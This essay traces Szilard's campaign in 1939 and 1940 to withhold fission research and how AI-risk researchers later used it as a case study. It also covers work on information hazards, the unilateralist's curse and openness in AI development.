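Flerov's letter is good evidence that someone abroad worked out what the silence was hiding, but its effect is much less clear. Igor Golovin, who had worked on the Soviet bomb, said in 1989 that nobody yet knew why the government had reconsidered, and that the letter may have played some role. Stalin also had other sources. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies*, Soviet intelligence learned of large British and American efforts soon after the German invasion in June 1941, and these reports made the Kremlin more interested in its nuclear scientists.

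Soviet leaders had also heard the proposal before, without any hint from foreign journals. In February 1941 the physicist Viktor Maslov urged the defence commissar to begin military work on atomic energy (Maslov 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*). According to the archive's summary, the letter was a final attempt in the face of strong criticism from leading Moscow scientists. Flerov complained that the government's science representative had not answered his earlier letters. The spies' reports probably did more to change Stalin's mind, since they described actual programmes and Flerov could offer only an inference. In November 1942 Stalin asked four senior scientists whether a bomb was possible within a few years, and then approved a project under Kurchatov.

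The first release of Smyth's official history, in August 1945, mentioned that reactors can "poison" themselves because fission produces substances that absorb neutrons. Officials had meant to keep this secret and deleted the sentence from the next version. According to Ord, Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and similarly inferred from the deletion that the problem was important.

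Continued publication, conversely, could indicate that a country had no crash bomb programme. German journals printed some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by leading scientists whom a bomb project would have needed. Peierls checked the journals during the first few years of the war and found no sign of a crash programme. In August 1942 he and Klaus Fuchs reviewed about six months of German papers and again found little of importance. Popp and colleagues describe a letter of March 1944 in which Oppenheimer, by then director of Los Alamos, discussed a newly published German paper on uranium. Taken at face value, the paper suggested that the Germans were far behind, but Oppenheimer warned that their ignorance might be feigned. The Allies could not rely on such evidence, and by then the Manhattan Project had too much momentum to stop.

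A country could reveal something about its programme by publishing research or by ceasing to publish it. To hide that it had a programme, it would have had to keep printing believable but unimportant papers on fission. Breit's committee only withheld papers, so it could not hide that American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. Even that information was useful to a government deciding whether to spend a fortune on a programme. Ord argues that the feasibility of atomic weapons was among the most important secrets, because nobody wanted to pay for a programme that might fail. He notes that the Soviet programme grew in 1942 and again immediately after Hiroshima.

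### Could Germany have built a bomb at all?

How much secrecy could have helped depends on how close Germany was to a bomb. Popp and colleagues used the Manhattan Project's costs and timetables to estimate what a German project would have needed, and concluded that a uranium bomb was out of reach. The American plants that separated uranium-235 cost about $1.2 billion, and one of them used 1.85 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in about two years. Such plants would also have been easy targets for bombers.

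Producing plutonium was cheaper than enriching uranium. The American reactors and chemical plants at Hanford had cost about $390 million by the end of 1945, which Popp and colleagues put at roughly half the economic burden of Germany's V-2 rocket programme. In a deliberately best-case scenario with no serious delays, they think Germany might just have been able to build a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun an aggressive, coordinated project by about mid-1940.

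Germany's uranium project employed fewer than a hundred people and cost about 10 million marks over the whole war, against 2 billion for the V-2. A natural-uranium reactor makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power, so a 100-megawatt reactor would need 80 days to make the 6 kilograms for one bomb. The first American heavy-water reactor used about 6,300 kilograms of heavy water, or 35 months of output from the Norwegian plant at its improved rate of 180 kilograms a month. That reactor ran at only 0.3 megawatts and would have needed more than 70 years to make 6 kilograms of plutonium. Heisenberg's last experiment used about 1,400 kilograms of heavy water and never reached a chain reaction.

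Historians disagree about why Germany did not try harder. Popp and de Klerk argued in 2023 that the scientists, and even the Army Ordnance Office, deliberately avoided progress so as not to interest the Nazi leadership in a bomb. Kant is more sceptical, believing that Heisenberg and Weizsäcker had little interest in technical and military problems, and that Weizsäcker gave ethical reasons only later. Deliberate restraint is hard to test because the evidence for it is mostly an absence of work. Popp and colleagues wrote more cautiously in 2026 that nobody will ever know the scientists' reasons. The practical explanations are better documented. Germany expected a short war, shared out its uranium poorly and lacked cyclotrons.

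This limits what secrecy could have achieved, but it does not show that Szilard was wrong to want it. He was collecting withheld papers in the spring and summer of 1940, the last months in which Popp and colleagues think Germany could have started in time. A discovery that persuaded the German Army then would have been much more dangerous than the same one in 1942. Physicists in New York could not have known how small the German effort would remain.

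Popp and colleagues think the greatest obstacle to a German programme was the lack of anything like the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, which never appeared in an American journal. Frisch and Peierls, both refugees working in Birmingham, wrote the short memorandum for the British government in March 1940. They explained that nearly pure uranium-235 could explode through fast neutrons, without a moderator, and estimated how much a bomb would need. Their estimate was much too low, but the essential physics was right, and officials could base a decision on it. Heisenberg had given a nuclear explosive about half a page in a long report on reactors, and treated it as a reactor running out of control. No German physicist is known to have produced anything comparable, though Popp and colleagues think several were capable of it.

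If Frisch and Peierls had published their memorandum, German officials would have had a scientific case for a bomb at about the last moment when building one might have been feasible. This is a stronger example of useful silence than the withholding of Fermi's graphite results, because the information was correct, German physicists lacked it, and it bore directly on whether to start a programme. The judgement is still counterfactual. The memorandum might have led Germany into an unaffordable attempt to separate uranium-235, or the Army might have ignored it, as it largely ignored plutonium.

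## How the episode became an AI case study, 2013–2016

For people worried about advanced AI, the effect of Szilard's secrecy was part of the larger question of whether anyone can usefully prepare for a dangerous technology decades before it exists. In 2013 they were trying to prepare for machines that nobody knew how to build, and even some sympathetic readers doubted that such early work could help. They could not settle the question by experiment, so they looked for precedents. Much of the search took place on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, and MIRI turned it into a research project.

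### The discussions of 2013

*A brief history of ethically concerned scientists* (2013), a LessWrong post that drew on research by Vincent Fagot, listed scientists who had worried about the uses of their work. Leonardo da Vinci refused to publish his plans for submarines. Lewis Fry Richardson, a meteorologist, destroyed unpublished research when he realised that the military wanted it for poison gas. The list ended with computing, where Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that machines might act too fast for people to correct their mistakes. The post concluded that many norms of science date from a time when scientists saw little need to worry about how others used their results.

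Many readers took this as a plea for secrecy, so the author edited the opening to remove a mention of hiding one's work and added a paragraph denying that any one approach was correct. Several of the examples had little to do with secrecy. The botanist Arthur Galston, for instance, whose research the US military had used to develop Agent Orange, campaigned against spraying it and thought scientists should stay involved with their discoveries to the end.

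The passage on Szilard covers his patent, his part in the Einstein letter and his 1945 petition against using the bomb on Japan. It leaves out his most sustained attempt at secrecy, the 1939–1940 campaign to stop publication of fission research. It also credits him with helping to start the Manhattan Project, a claim that Grace's research later called into question.

One reader noticed that, of the scientists in the post, only the biologists had stopped a dangerous experiment before anyone carried it out. Others replied that a history like this was bound to look discouraging, because a scientist who hides a discovery completely leaves nothing for historians to find. Szilard's campaign is a partial exception, because the *Physical Review* kept the withheld papers, so historians can read them.

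Another reader cited Jared Diamond's argument that discoveries come when conditions are right, give or take a few decades, whoever makes them. Someone answered that even a few years can matter in a major war. This fits Szilard's aim, since he only had to delay Germany until the war was over. But the same reader added that delay does not always help, because if the bomb had arrived in the 1950s, without the example of Hiroshima, the United States and the Soviet Union might have been more likely to use it on each other.

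A reader who knew the biography *Genius in the Shadows* pointed out that Szilard's secrecy about the chain reaction made it hard for him to get help with his research between 1934 and 1940, so it arguably slowed everyone down, not just the Germans. Before 1939, disbelief probably kept away more helpers than secrecy did. Still, anyone who wants to warn people about a technology without explaining how it works faces the same difficulty in getting help.

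A second LessWrong discussion that year was about whether the world's elites could be relied on to handle the creation of AI. The comments included long passages from Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, many about Szilard's circle. The passages show how differently able people reacted to the same news. Bohr insisted that physicists would never succeed in producing nuclear energy. Harteck's letter to the German War Office reached the Army physicist Kurt Diebner within weeks, and Diebner took it to Hans Geiger, a leading experimenter. Geiger recommended pursuing the research, and the War Office agreed. Einstein had never thought of a chain reaction, but he understood it at once and was willing to raise an alarm that might turn out to be false. Szilard thought this made Einstein unusual, because most scientists were afraid of making fools of themselves.

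The passages also make a better case for Bohr than the story alone does. As Rhodes tells it, Bohr had spent decades building physics into an international community that could serve as a small model of a united world. Its scientists had to report unfavourable results as well as favourable ones, where everyone could check them, and secrecy would have ended that. Wigner recalled that Bohr's opponents had a political hope too. They expected atomic weapons to force nations to accept a common authority over their armies, and this hope spurred them on almost as much as their fear of German bombs. So the physicists who wanted to keep fission research from Germany were trying to reduce a risk, but they also wanted the bomb to exist.

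### An objection to MIRI's own work

MIRI's project began as an attempt to make the best possible case against MIRI. In July 2013 its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to develop the objection that nobody can know what to do about AI so far in advance, even if it is fairly likely to arrive later in the century. Sinick published Muehlhauser's instructions in *Can we know what to do about AI?* (2013). Muehlhauser thought there might be many weak arguments and historical examples suggesting that narrowly targeted actions rarely push distant events in a good direction, and may have no lasting effect or backfire. If so, MIRI's mathematical research on safe AI was a poor bet, and people would do better to improve decision-making in general so that society could handle whatever crisis came.

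The two men listed eleven possible precedents, all involving people who looked ten or more years ahead. These included Svante Arrhenius's 1896 prediction of climate change, a study of reactor safety and China's one-child policy. They listed Szilard for his patent, which they described as an attempt to keep the atomic bomb secret from Germany.

Readers quickly pointed out that many cases on the list are famous because somebody turned out to be right or had a large effect, and one reader therefore called the ratio of successes to failures "almost meaningless". Sinick thought that was too strong and said the project would not simply count successes. The reader was right about the ratio, but a single well-documented case can still show how an early action went wrong or which circumstances it needed to work, and Szilard's case is more useful for this than for counting successes.

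MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades* appeared on 4 September 2013, after Sinick had looked at only a few cases, because MIRI wanted feedback before going further. MIRI had also committed in advance to publishing the whole email exchange behind the findings, so readers could see the reasoning as well as the results.

### The six features

Grace took over the historical work and made the question more specific. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a companion study of how biologists dealt with the risks of recombinant DNA, explains the question's origin. MIRI's researchers had asked Alexander Berger of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, what made AI safety work look unpromising to him. They chose six features from his answer, and Grace wanted to know whether successful efforts with those features are really so rare.

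AI Impacts, a research project that Grace helped to found, applied the features to Szilard's efforts in *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), relying on Grace's research. It pointed out that successes could be scarce either because few people have tried to act in such circumstances or because those who tried failed, and that only a record of failure would justify pessimism about AI safety.

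The table gives AI Impacts' verdicts on the patent, the secrecy campaign and the Einstein letter.

| Feature | Patent, 1934–1936 | Secrecy campaign, 1939–1940 | Einstein letter, 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty: the danger is unlike earlier problems | Fairly novel | Mostly as for the patent | Mostly as for the patent |
| Low scientific concern: leading scientists are not very worried | Yes, for at least five years | Mostly as for the patent | Mostly as for the patent |
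| Complex prediction: the reasoning is more complicated than the basic physics of climate change | Yes, with speculative physics and several steps from there to a weapon | Mostly as for the patent | Mostly as for the patent |
| Specific solution: the action is of little use if the danger is not real | Fairly specific, though it might have encouraged research at home | More specific, since it mostly slowed research abroad | Less specific, since it was meant to speed research at home |
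| Low feedback: one attempt, with little chance to learn | Probably | Mostly as for the patent | Mostly as for the patent |
| Early action: at least 15 years before the expected event | Quite plausible; the bomb came after 11 | Less likely, but still plausible | Unclear; the bomb came after 6 |

AI Impacts called the patent a "reasonably good example" of the class and thought the secrecy campaign fit better in one respect, its narrow purpose. It rated the Wells novel that had impressed Szilard slightly lower, because people write novels for many reasons and Wells may not have been trying to prevent anything.

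The scores for the patent seem about right, except perhaps on timing. Whether Szilard acted early depends on when he expected the bomb, which nobody knows. Wellerstein told Grace that Szilard was less concerned about the Germans in 1934 than in 1939, and said he was not sure how concrete a threat Szilard had in mind.

The scores for the secrecy campaign are much too generous, because AI Impacts carried most of them over from the patent on the grounds that the problem was the same. The circumstances had changed, even though the danger had not. Szilard had almost no support in 1934 but several prominent allies by April 1939. The reasoning had also become simpler, since physicists could look for neutrons from fission and count them. And Szilard feared a German bomb in a war he thought was about to start, so he can hardly have expected the danger to be fifteen years away.

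The physicists also got plenty of feedback during the campaign. The April 1939 attempt failed, and Breit's 1940 system avoided several of its weaknesses. If they had had only one attempt, the campaign would have been remembered as a failure.

Szilard's patent is the best example of early, lonely action, but it achieved almost nothing. That one failure is weak evidence that such efforts always fail. Still, anyone who cites Szilard to show that they can work has to explain why his success, the campaign that changed what physicists published, came late and with many allies.

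The companion study supports the same conclusion. In July 1974 a committee led by the biologist Paul Berg asked for a voluntary halt to certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and according to Grace, everyone complied until a conference at Asilomar in California lifted the halt in February 1975. Biologists had something close to the universal agreement that Joliot had asked for. They also had advantages Szilard lacked in 1939. The request came from some of the most prominent people in the field, and the danger was also relatively immediate, according to a summary on MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* page. The summary adds that the danger turned out to be effectively nonexistent, although the conference seems to have improved laboratory safety in general. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can pause their research together, but poor evidence that they can do so for a danger decades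 away that most of them doubt.

Grace asked Wellerstein whether he knew of other cases in which someone had predicted a problem many years ahead and done something useful about it. He could offer only cases that came close. He said that many people at the end of the Second World War expected nuclear-tipped rockets, but that little was done about them except to invest in the technology.

### What Grace's report concluded

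Grace's 72-page report, *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), draws on primary and secondary sources and two interviews, one of them with Wellerstein in April 2014. MIRI announced five conclusions from the report and warned that nobody had vetted them separately. The Future of Life Institute, another organisation concerned with AI risk, reposted MIRI's announcement on 16 November 2015. Ord later thanked Grace for help with his own study of the bomb.

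The first conclusion is that Szilard made several important and successful predictions over the medium term. He predicted that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, that it could produce bombs thousands of times as powerful as existing ones, and that such bombs could play a critical part in the conflict with Germany. The first two predictions were clearly right, although in 1934 he had the wrong mechanism. The third is harder to judge because Germany surrendered before anyone had tested a bomb, so atomic weapons affected that conflict only through fear of them.

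The report's second conclusion is that Szilard's patent neither hid the idea nor brought it to the military's attention, either of which may have been his aim. This is a useful correction to the 2013 list, which assumed he was hiding the idea from Germany.

MIRI's announcement says that Szilard caused physicists to withhold many sensitive results and seems to have encouraged further secrecy, but that the effort largely ended when Joliot refused to hold back a paper. That is true of the 1939 effort, but the more successful one came a year later. The full report evidently recognises this, since AI Impacts quotes a passage from it that describes Szilard as known throughout American physics by May 1940 as the leading advocate of secrecy about fission. The announcement also says that Joliot's paper caused several world powers to start nuclear weapons programmes, which is plausible for Britain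 but doubtful for Germany.

The fourth conclusion matters most for AI. Overall, Szilard's efforts "probably slowed the German nuclear project in expectation", but this may have made little difference, because the German project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons.

"In expectation" means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose that withholding papers had a one-in-five chance of delaying Germany by a year and otherwise had no effect. The expected delay would then be about ten weeks, even though the most likely delay was zero. Suppose also that there was a one-in-twenty chance of Germany getting close enough to a bomb for a year's delay to matter. If the two chances were independent, secrecy had a 1% chance of changing the outcome. These figures are invented, but they show how Grace can hold that secrecy probably changed nothing and was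 still worth attempting, since even a 1% chance of keeping an atomic bomb from Hitler would easily justify delaying some papers.

Judging the campaign by its expected effect suits the physicists' situation, since they had to decide without knowing how badly the German project would go. But such a judgment is hard to check in hindsight, because an estimate that secrecy probably helped on average could be right even if secrecy turned out to have no effect. Evidence about how secrecy could have worked is still relevant to the estimate. Research published in 2025 has weakened the best-known example, Fermi's graphite measurement, which is some reason to lower the estimate.

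The last conclusion is that Szilard and Einstein did alert Roosevelt in 1939, which led to the Advisory Committee on Uranium, but that the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. Wellerstein went further in the interview, saying that Roosevelt's adviser Sachs already knew about fission and used the letter as a final excuse to get the president's attention. In his view, if the committee had never existed, a similar one would probably have formed elsewhere in the government, perhaps at the Naval Research Laboratory. He placed the turning point at the British report of 1941, after which Vannevar Bush took control of fission research and sped it up. Wellerstein allowed that the committee may have helped by involving scientists who would otherwise have gone into other war work. Two months later he took up the same question on his blog, Restricted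 Data, in a post called "A bomb without Einstein?"

The case became much less flattering to Szilard between 2013 and 2015. LessWrong readers had read that he foresaw the bomb, hid his patent from the Nazis and got the Manhattan Project started. Grace agreed that he had foreseen the bomb, but found that the patent had achieved neither of its possible aims and traced the American bomb mainly to other people. In Grace's account, his remaining practical influence was the secrecy campaign, which the first LessWrong post had not mentioned.

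### How successful was the secrecy?

Weart and Wellerstein both rate the campaign more highly than MIRI did in its announcement, for different reasons. Weart looked at what American physicists published, and by that measure the campaign succeeded late, in 1940. Grace asked how it affected the German bomb project, and even almost perfect censorship can have little effect on an enemy who is failing anyway.

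Wellerstein told Grace that the campaign was Szilard's most important contribution, more so than the patent or the letter, because it got physicists thinking concretely about secrecy and created institutions that lasted a very long time. He thought that even the failed attempt prepared them for the publication review system that the government later absorbed. He may give Szilard a little too much credit, since Breit set up that system. Wellerstein also said his interpretations were stronger than those in most histories, but he doubted that serious historians would find his account very controversial.

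Vannevar Bush's view is the most awkward one for anyone who wants to copy Szilard. A temporary agreement among scientists became a permanent, state-controlled system, and some of the people who ran it did not believe it could keep them safe. In September 1945 Bush warned President Truman that the country could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists. He expected a closed system to lead to a secret arms race in which Russia would gain more from American research than the United States gained from Russia's.

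Bush therefore favoured international control of atomic energy. Critics said that sharing knowledge would give away a weapon in the middle of hard negotiations, but he replied that there was "no powder in the gun". Szilard also wanted international control, but he disagreed with Bush about secrecy. According to the LessWrong reader who cited his biography, Szilard thought after Hiroshima that the government was publishing too much about the bomb, and that it should withhold information and offer to release it in return for an agreement. His reason for secrecy had changed since 1939, when he wanted it to slow Germany.

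### The more familiar use of Szilard

People more often cite Szilard in arguments about AI for a different reason. They take Rutherford's "moonshine" speech and Szilard's response to it as a lesson that experts may dismiss a technology just before it arrives. Restricted Data calls the question of whether Szilard should have been taken more seriously a common point of confusion in writing on nuclear history.

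That lesson is about forecasting, while Grace's project was about whether acting on a forecast does any good. Someone could accept that experts are often too confident about what cannot be done and still doubt that anyone can usefully prepare for the developments they dismiss. Rutherford's mistake is not evidence of whether secrecy slows a rival, and it is not very strong evidence about forecasting either, because people remember the experts who were wrong about atomic energy and forget those who were right about schemes that failed.

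A later example is better, because fission was already known by then. The blog post *Don't Worry* discusses an article from about two years before the Manhattan Project, which reassured readers that a chain reaction in uranium would run out by itself. French researchers had found that this happened in a large mass of uranium under water. They warned that it might happen only in those conditions, but according to the article, most scientists thought it was very likely true in general. The French were right to be cautious, because a reactor could use graphite instead of water.

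According to the blog post, the article was an honest account of what people knew at the time and was unlikely to be deliberate disinformation. But by the spring of 1940, Szilard's reactor paper and Fermi's graphite measurement remained unpublished, so anyone who judged the danger from the journals would have had more reason for comfort than the physicists at Columbia had.

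## Withholding results when any one group can publish, 2016–2020

While Grace was studying whether Szilard's efforts had worked, several researchers at Oxford University were working on a more general question. If several groups hold the same dangerous result and any one of them can publish it, should a group that thinks publication harmful hold back, and can it expect the others to do the same? They wrote mainly about biology and AI. Some mention the atomic bomb, but none analysed the Paris refusal, so applying their ideas to it goes beyond what they wrote.

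### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The term does not cover lies or mistakes. The French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission was wrong, but readers correctly concluded from it that a chain reaction was probably possible.

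Bostrom distinguishes several ways information can do harm. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint or the genetic sequence of a virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable reader can develop without further help, and one of his examples is using fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to a possibility that is already public. Bostrom mentions Szilard only in a footnote. He thinks physicists before the war could perhaps be excused for not expecting harm from basic research, but that Szilard's example suggests they could have avoided much of this naivety as early as 1933.

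Under this scheme, the French note of March 1939 was mainly an idea hazard, Fermi's carbon measurement was a data hazard, and the newspaper stories about exploding uranium were attention hazards. The idea of an attention hazard weakens one of Joliot's reasons for publishing, that journals and newspapers had already explained what the discovery might mean. An enemy has many possible weapons to investigate, so another publication can still do harm by showing which ones are worth the effort. The French note of April did something like this when it convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real prospect.

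Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable. Flerov drew that conclusion in 1942 from the lack of fission papers in foreign journals, though Bostrom does not mention him.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) begins with an imaginary team of vaccine researchers who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the result is too dangerous to publish. One disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everyone knows. Nobody in the story is selfish or especially careless. The result gets out because, in practice, whoever is most optimistic about publishing it decides for the whole team.

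The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for an action to happen too often when each of several well-meaning people can take it alone. The idea comes from what economists call the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

In the model, N laboratories each estimate the value of publishing. Call the true value V. Each estimate equals V plus a random error, and a laboratory publishes if its own estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x, the chance that at least one laboratory publishes is

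P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose that publishing is harmful, with V = −1, and that the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A laboratory will then publish only if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability of 16%. The chance that at least one laboratory publishes is 29% with two laboratories, 58% with five, and 82% with ten. The chance rises because there are more laboratories that could make a large mistake, even though each is no worse at judging.

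The same arithmetic applies to an agreement that needs everyone's cooperation, because any member can spoil it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the Norse god Baldr, who could return from the dead only if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused. If a secrecy agreement among five laboratories has a true value of +1, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly think it harmful and break it.

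Their remedy is a "principle of conformity". People who can act alone should make themselves less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the bias. They can do this by pooling what they know, by discounting their own judgement, or by leaving the decision to the group. For the five laboratories in the example, the results would be:

| How the five laboratories decide | Chance that they publish the harmful result |
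|---|---|
| Each follows its own estimate | 58% |
| One laboratory, chosen arbitrarily, decides for all | 16% |
| They take a majority vote | 3% |
| They average their estimates and act on the average | 1% |

Laboratories can discount their own judgement without talking to each other, which helps when talking would itself spread the secret. Each laboratory asks what it should believe if it turns out to be the only one in favour of publishing. Under the paper's assumptions about how often actions are harmful, it should publish only if its estimate of the value of publishing is above 0.54 when there are two laboratories, and above 1 when there are four.

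### Deference in 1939

Part of the Paris story fits this model. The French thought an atomic bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, so they saw less harm in publishing than Szilard did. But the model treats the laboratories' errors as independent, and Joliot, Fermi and Bohr all doubted the bomb for much the same reason: they pictured it as tons of natural uranium. When everyone makes the same mistake, adding laboratories does not make publication more likely. Also, only two groups, Paris and Columbia, were doing this kind of experiment, so the number of laboratories can explain only a little.

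Another condition of the model is that publication is harmful on balance. This is uncertain for the April note, which may have helped the British and American programmes more than the German one.

Bostrom and colleagues do give an example from 1939, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised that fission releases surplus neutrons and at first told nobody. When the war began, he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb. Bostrom and colleagues write that he thereby started the British bomb project by himself. This gives Rotblat too much credit, because George Thomson had decided to warn the British government that spring, after reading the French note, and by September anyone could read about the neutrons in *Nature*.

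Fermi is a better example of what "The Unilateralist's Curse" recommends. One of its slogans for leaving a decision to the group is "comply in action, defy in thought", and Fermi did this at least twice. In March 1939 he thought secrecy was wrong but went along with the majority, and in 1940 he thought it was absurd but went along with Pegram. Joliot, by contrast, cabled his own opinion and published.

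It is less clear what a vote would have decided in 1939, because the result depended on who voted. If Columbia had counted as in favour of secrecy, the two laboratories with something to withhold, Columbia and Paris, would have tied. Judging by Rabi's warning that nobody at Columbia except Szilard wanted to hold the papers back, the physicists there would have voted to publish. A vote of all the laboratories that Szilard's friends approached would have gone heavily for secrecy, but most of those had little to lose. Bostrom and colleagues recognise the difficulty but do not resolve it. They see arguments for a wider vote that includes the people an action will affect, and for a narrower one that excludes anyone who intends to go ahead whatever the result.

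They also suggest that people who cannot hold a vote should imagine one and follow the likely result. This rule would not have helped Joliot. As far as he knew, two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were behind the plan, so he would have guessed that most physicists were against it.

The main objection to the principle is historical. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved of them, and that it is unclear whether the principle would have done more good than harm in the past. They suggest that people may remember the mavericks who were right and forget the others. They add that scholars used to be too deferential for other reasons, so a bias towards acting alone may have been a useful correction. Science now rewards originality, they argue, and needs that correction less. *The Unilateralist’s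 “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, uses their concession to argue against the principle.

Szilard's career supports both sides. He was the maverick in 1935 and in January 1939, and a strong habit of deferring to colleagues might have kept him from raising the matter at all. But he needed others to agree to secrecy, while Joliot could end it by publishing. The principle restricts only actions like Joliot's, which one party can take alone, so Szilard could have followed it and still argued as hard as he liked.

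### The assurance problem

The model of the curse assumes that everyone wants only what is best for the world. It leaves out much of what worried the French, who doubted that other laboratories would keep the agreement and feared losing priority to one that broke it. A laboratory with these worries may agree that secrecy would be best and still publish. This is an assurance problem, in which each party would withhold its results if it were confident that the others would too.

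An invented example shows how confident a laboratory may need to be in the others before it stays silent. Six laboratories have the same result, and each values keeping it from Germany at 10 points. A laboratory that stays silent gets those 10 points if the other five also stay silent, and nothing if any of them publishes. A laboratory that publishes gets 5 points in credit, whatever the others do.

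If P is the probability that all five of the others stay silent, silence is worth 10P points on average and publishing is worth 5. Silence is therefore the better choice only if P is above 50%. If the others decide independently and each stays silent with probability q, then P = q⁵, and q must be above 87%. If a laboratory is 80% sure that each of the others will stay silent, the chance that all five will is only 33%. It will therefore publish, even though it wants secrecy and expects each of the others to cooperate.

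| Value of the credit, if the secret is worth 10 | Confidence needed in each of five others | Confidence needed if there is only one other |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72% | 20% |
| 5 | 87% | 50% |
| 8 | 96% | 80% |

The last column is closer to the real situation in April 1939, when Columbia was the French team's only rival. But the French thought many laboratories were working on the question, so they judged the agreement by something like the middle column.

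Szilard's friends could make silence more attractive by protecting priority and by giving the French better reasons to trust everyone else. The telegram of 31 March offered to protect priority. If a registered date at a journal had saved 3 of the 5 points of credit for a laboratory that stayed silent, that laboratory would have needed to be 72% confident, rather than 87%, that each of five others would stay silent too. The organisers did badly at building trust. They did not tell Joliot that the Washington group had promised to cooperate until he had already turned the proposal down once, and they did not tell him how many others had agreed.

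In his paper on information hazards, Bostrom describes a "norm hazard", the risk that true information will damage a norm that people follow only because they expect others to follow it. One of his examples is honesty in a country with little corruption. The news of Roberts's delayed neutrons was harmless in itself, but it damaged the norm of secrecy in this way because it suggested to the French that American laboratories were not keeping quiet.

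Joliot's letter suggests that the French team faced an assurance problem, since he wrote that he favoured an agreement in principle if every capable laboratory joined. The team's later recollections, as Weart reports them, partly contradict this, since the French also worried about funding and doubted that secrecy would work at all. If they valued secrecy at only 4 points and credit at 5, they would have preferred to publish even if they had trusted every other laboratory completely. A list of members would solve an assurance problem, but changing a preference for publishing would take credit, money or a greater fear of the bomb.

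Both problems probably played a part, and the war eased both in 1940.

### Would American silence have brought Joliot round?

Szilard argued in March 1939 that if Columbia withheld its results, Joliot would have to join, because otherwise the Americans could read his papers while he could not read theirs. In the example, this would add a reward for joining. Suppose that Joliot's team valued the secret at 4 points, the credit at 5 and access to American results at 2. Silence would then be worth 4P + 2, which is more than 5 if P is above 75%. So access to withheld results could, in principle, have won over a team that would otherwise have published however much it trusted the others.

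This could work only if the French valued the results enough, but they soon had their own estimate and no reason to think it was wrong.

American silence would also have made publishing more rewarding for Joliot, an effect missing from Szilard's argument. If Columbia had stayed quiet whatever happened, the French could have published without a competitor and taken all the credit. If this had raised the value of publishing from 5 points to 7, access worth 2 would no longer have been enough, even with complete trust. Columbia could have removed the extra reward by promising to publish as soon as Joliot did, but then a French refusal would have ended the secrecy at once, which is more or less what happened in April.

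Silence alone would probably not have changed Joliot's mind that spring. It might have worked later if Columbia had built a lead that Paris could not match, but the Columbia physicists would first have had to give up credit for months. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, describes the same pressure in AI, where researchers prefer employers who let them publish. He thinks this preference is probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, who gain most from showing what they can do.

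### Openness and the race to be first

Szilard wanted to keep results from one particular enemy, but in AI the more common argument against openness has been that it brings all competitors closer together, including well-meaning ones. When OpenAI was founded with a plan to share its work with everyone, Alexander (2015) argued in *Should AI Be Open?* that if everyone has the designs for a powerful AI, the most careless person in the world determines how fast it arrives. He illustrated this with a parable based on *The World Set Free*, the Wells novel that had impressed Szilard. In the parable, leaders in the 1920s worry that one country will monopolise atomic weapons, so they post every household instructions for a bomb made from car parts. The bomb tends to explode while its owner is building it, and within a week nobody is left. The parable assumes that the technology is easy to copy and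 very hard to control, which is the point in dispute.

Bostrom makes the case more carefully and does not refer to fission. If everyone can use the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, and the leader's advantage shrinks. Suppose that making an advanced system safe takes six months of extra work after the rest is finished. A developer with a lead of a year can stop to do that work and stay ahead, but one with a lead of a month would lose its lead to a less careful competitor. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without the safeguards. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that the competitors need not be well-meaning or mistaken and may simply want to win.

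Bostrom thinks it is clearly good for AI developers to be open about safety techniques, provided this does not give away too much else, and he generally welcomes openness about their goals. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may also intensify the race. In one simple model he cites, such openness intensifies the race even if it reveals nothing about how to build the systems. Fermi's letter of February 1939 may have had a similar effect in a small way, since the French learned from it that they had a competitor but received no results.

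Bostrom also considers starting open and closing later. If the dangerous stage is far off, most of what researchers publish now would have spread by then anyway, so early openness may do little harm. Szilard's "second line of defense" of July 1939 relied on a similar hope that physicists could still withhold the most dangerous results later. It is hard to notice when that time has come, and McMillan and Abelson failed to do so when they published their letter on neptunium.

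In a note, Bostrom suggests that a trusted neutral party could monitor progress at several organisations, help them coordinate and perhaps settle disputes. Nobody did this in April 1939, when a neutral party could have told Joliot who had agreed, and told Rabi that Goldhaber was part of the scheme.

### Who gains from a publication?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing a result helps the people who would misuse it more than the people trying to stop them. They wrote after a dispute over the release of text-generating AI models, in which both sides borrowed arguments from computer security. Publishing a software flaw often makes everyone safer, because programmers can usually fix it within weeks and send the update to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that this holds for AI. A criminal who uses AI to imitate a chief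 executive's voice on the telephone exploits people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which a software update can't change.

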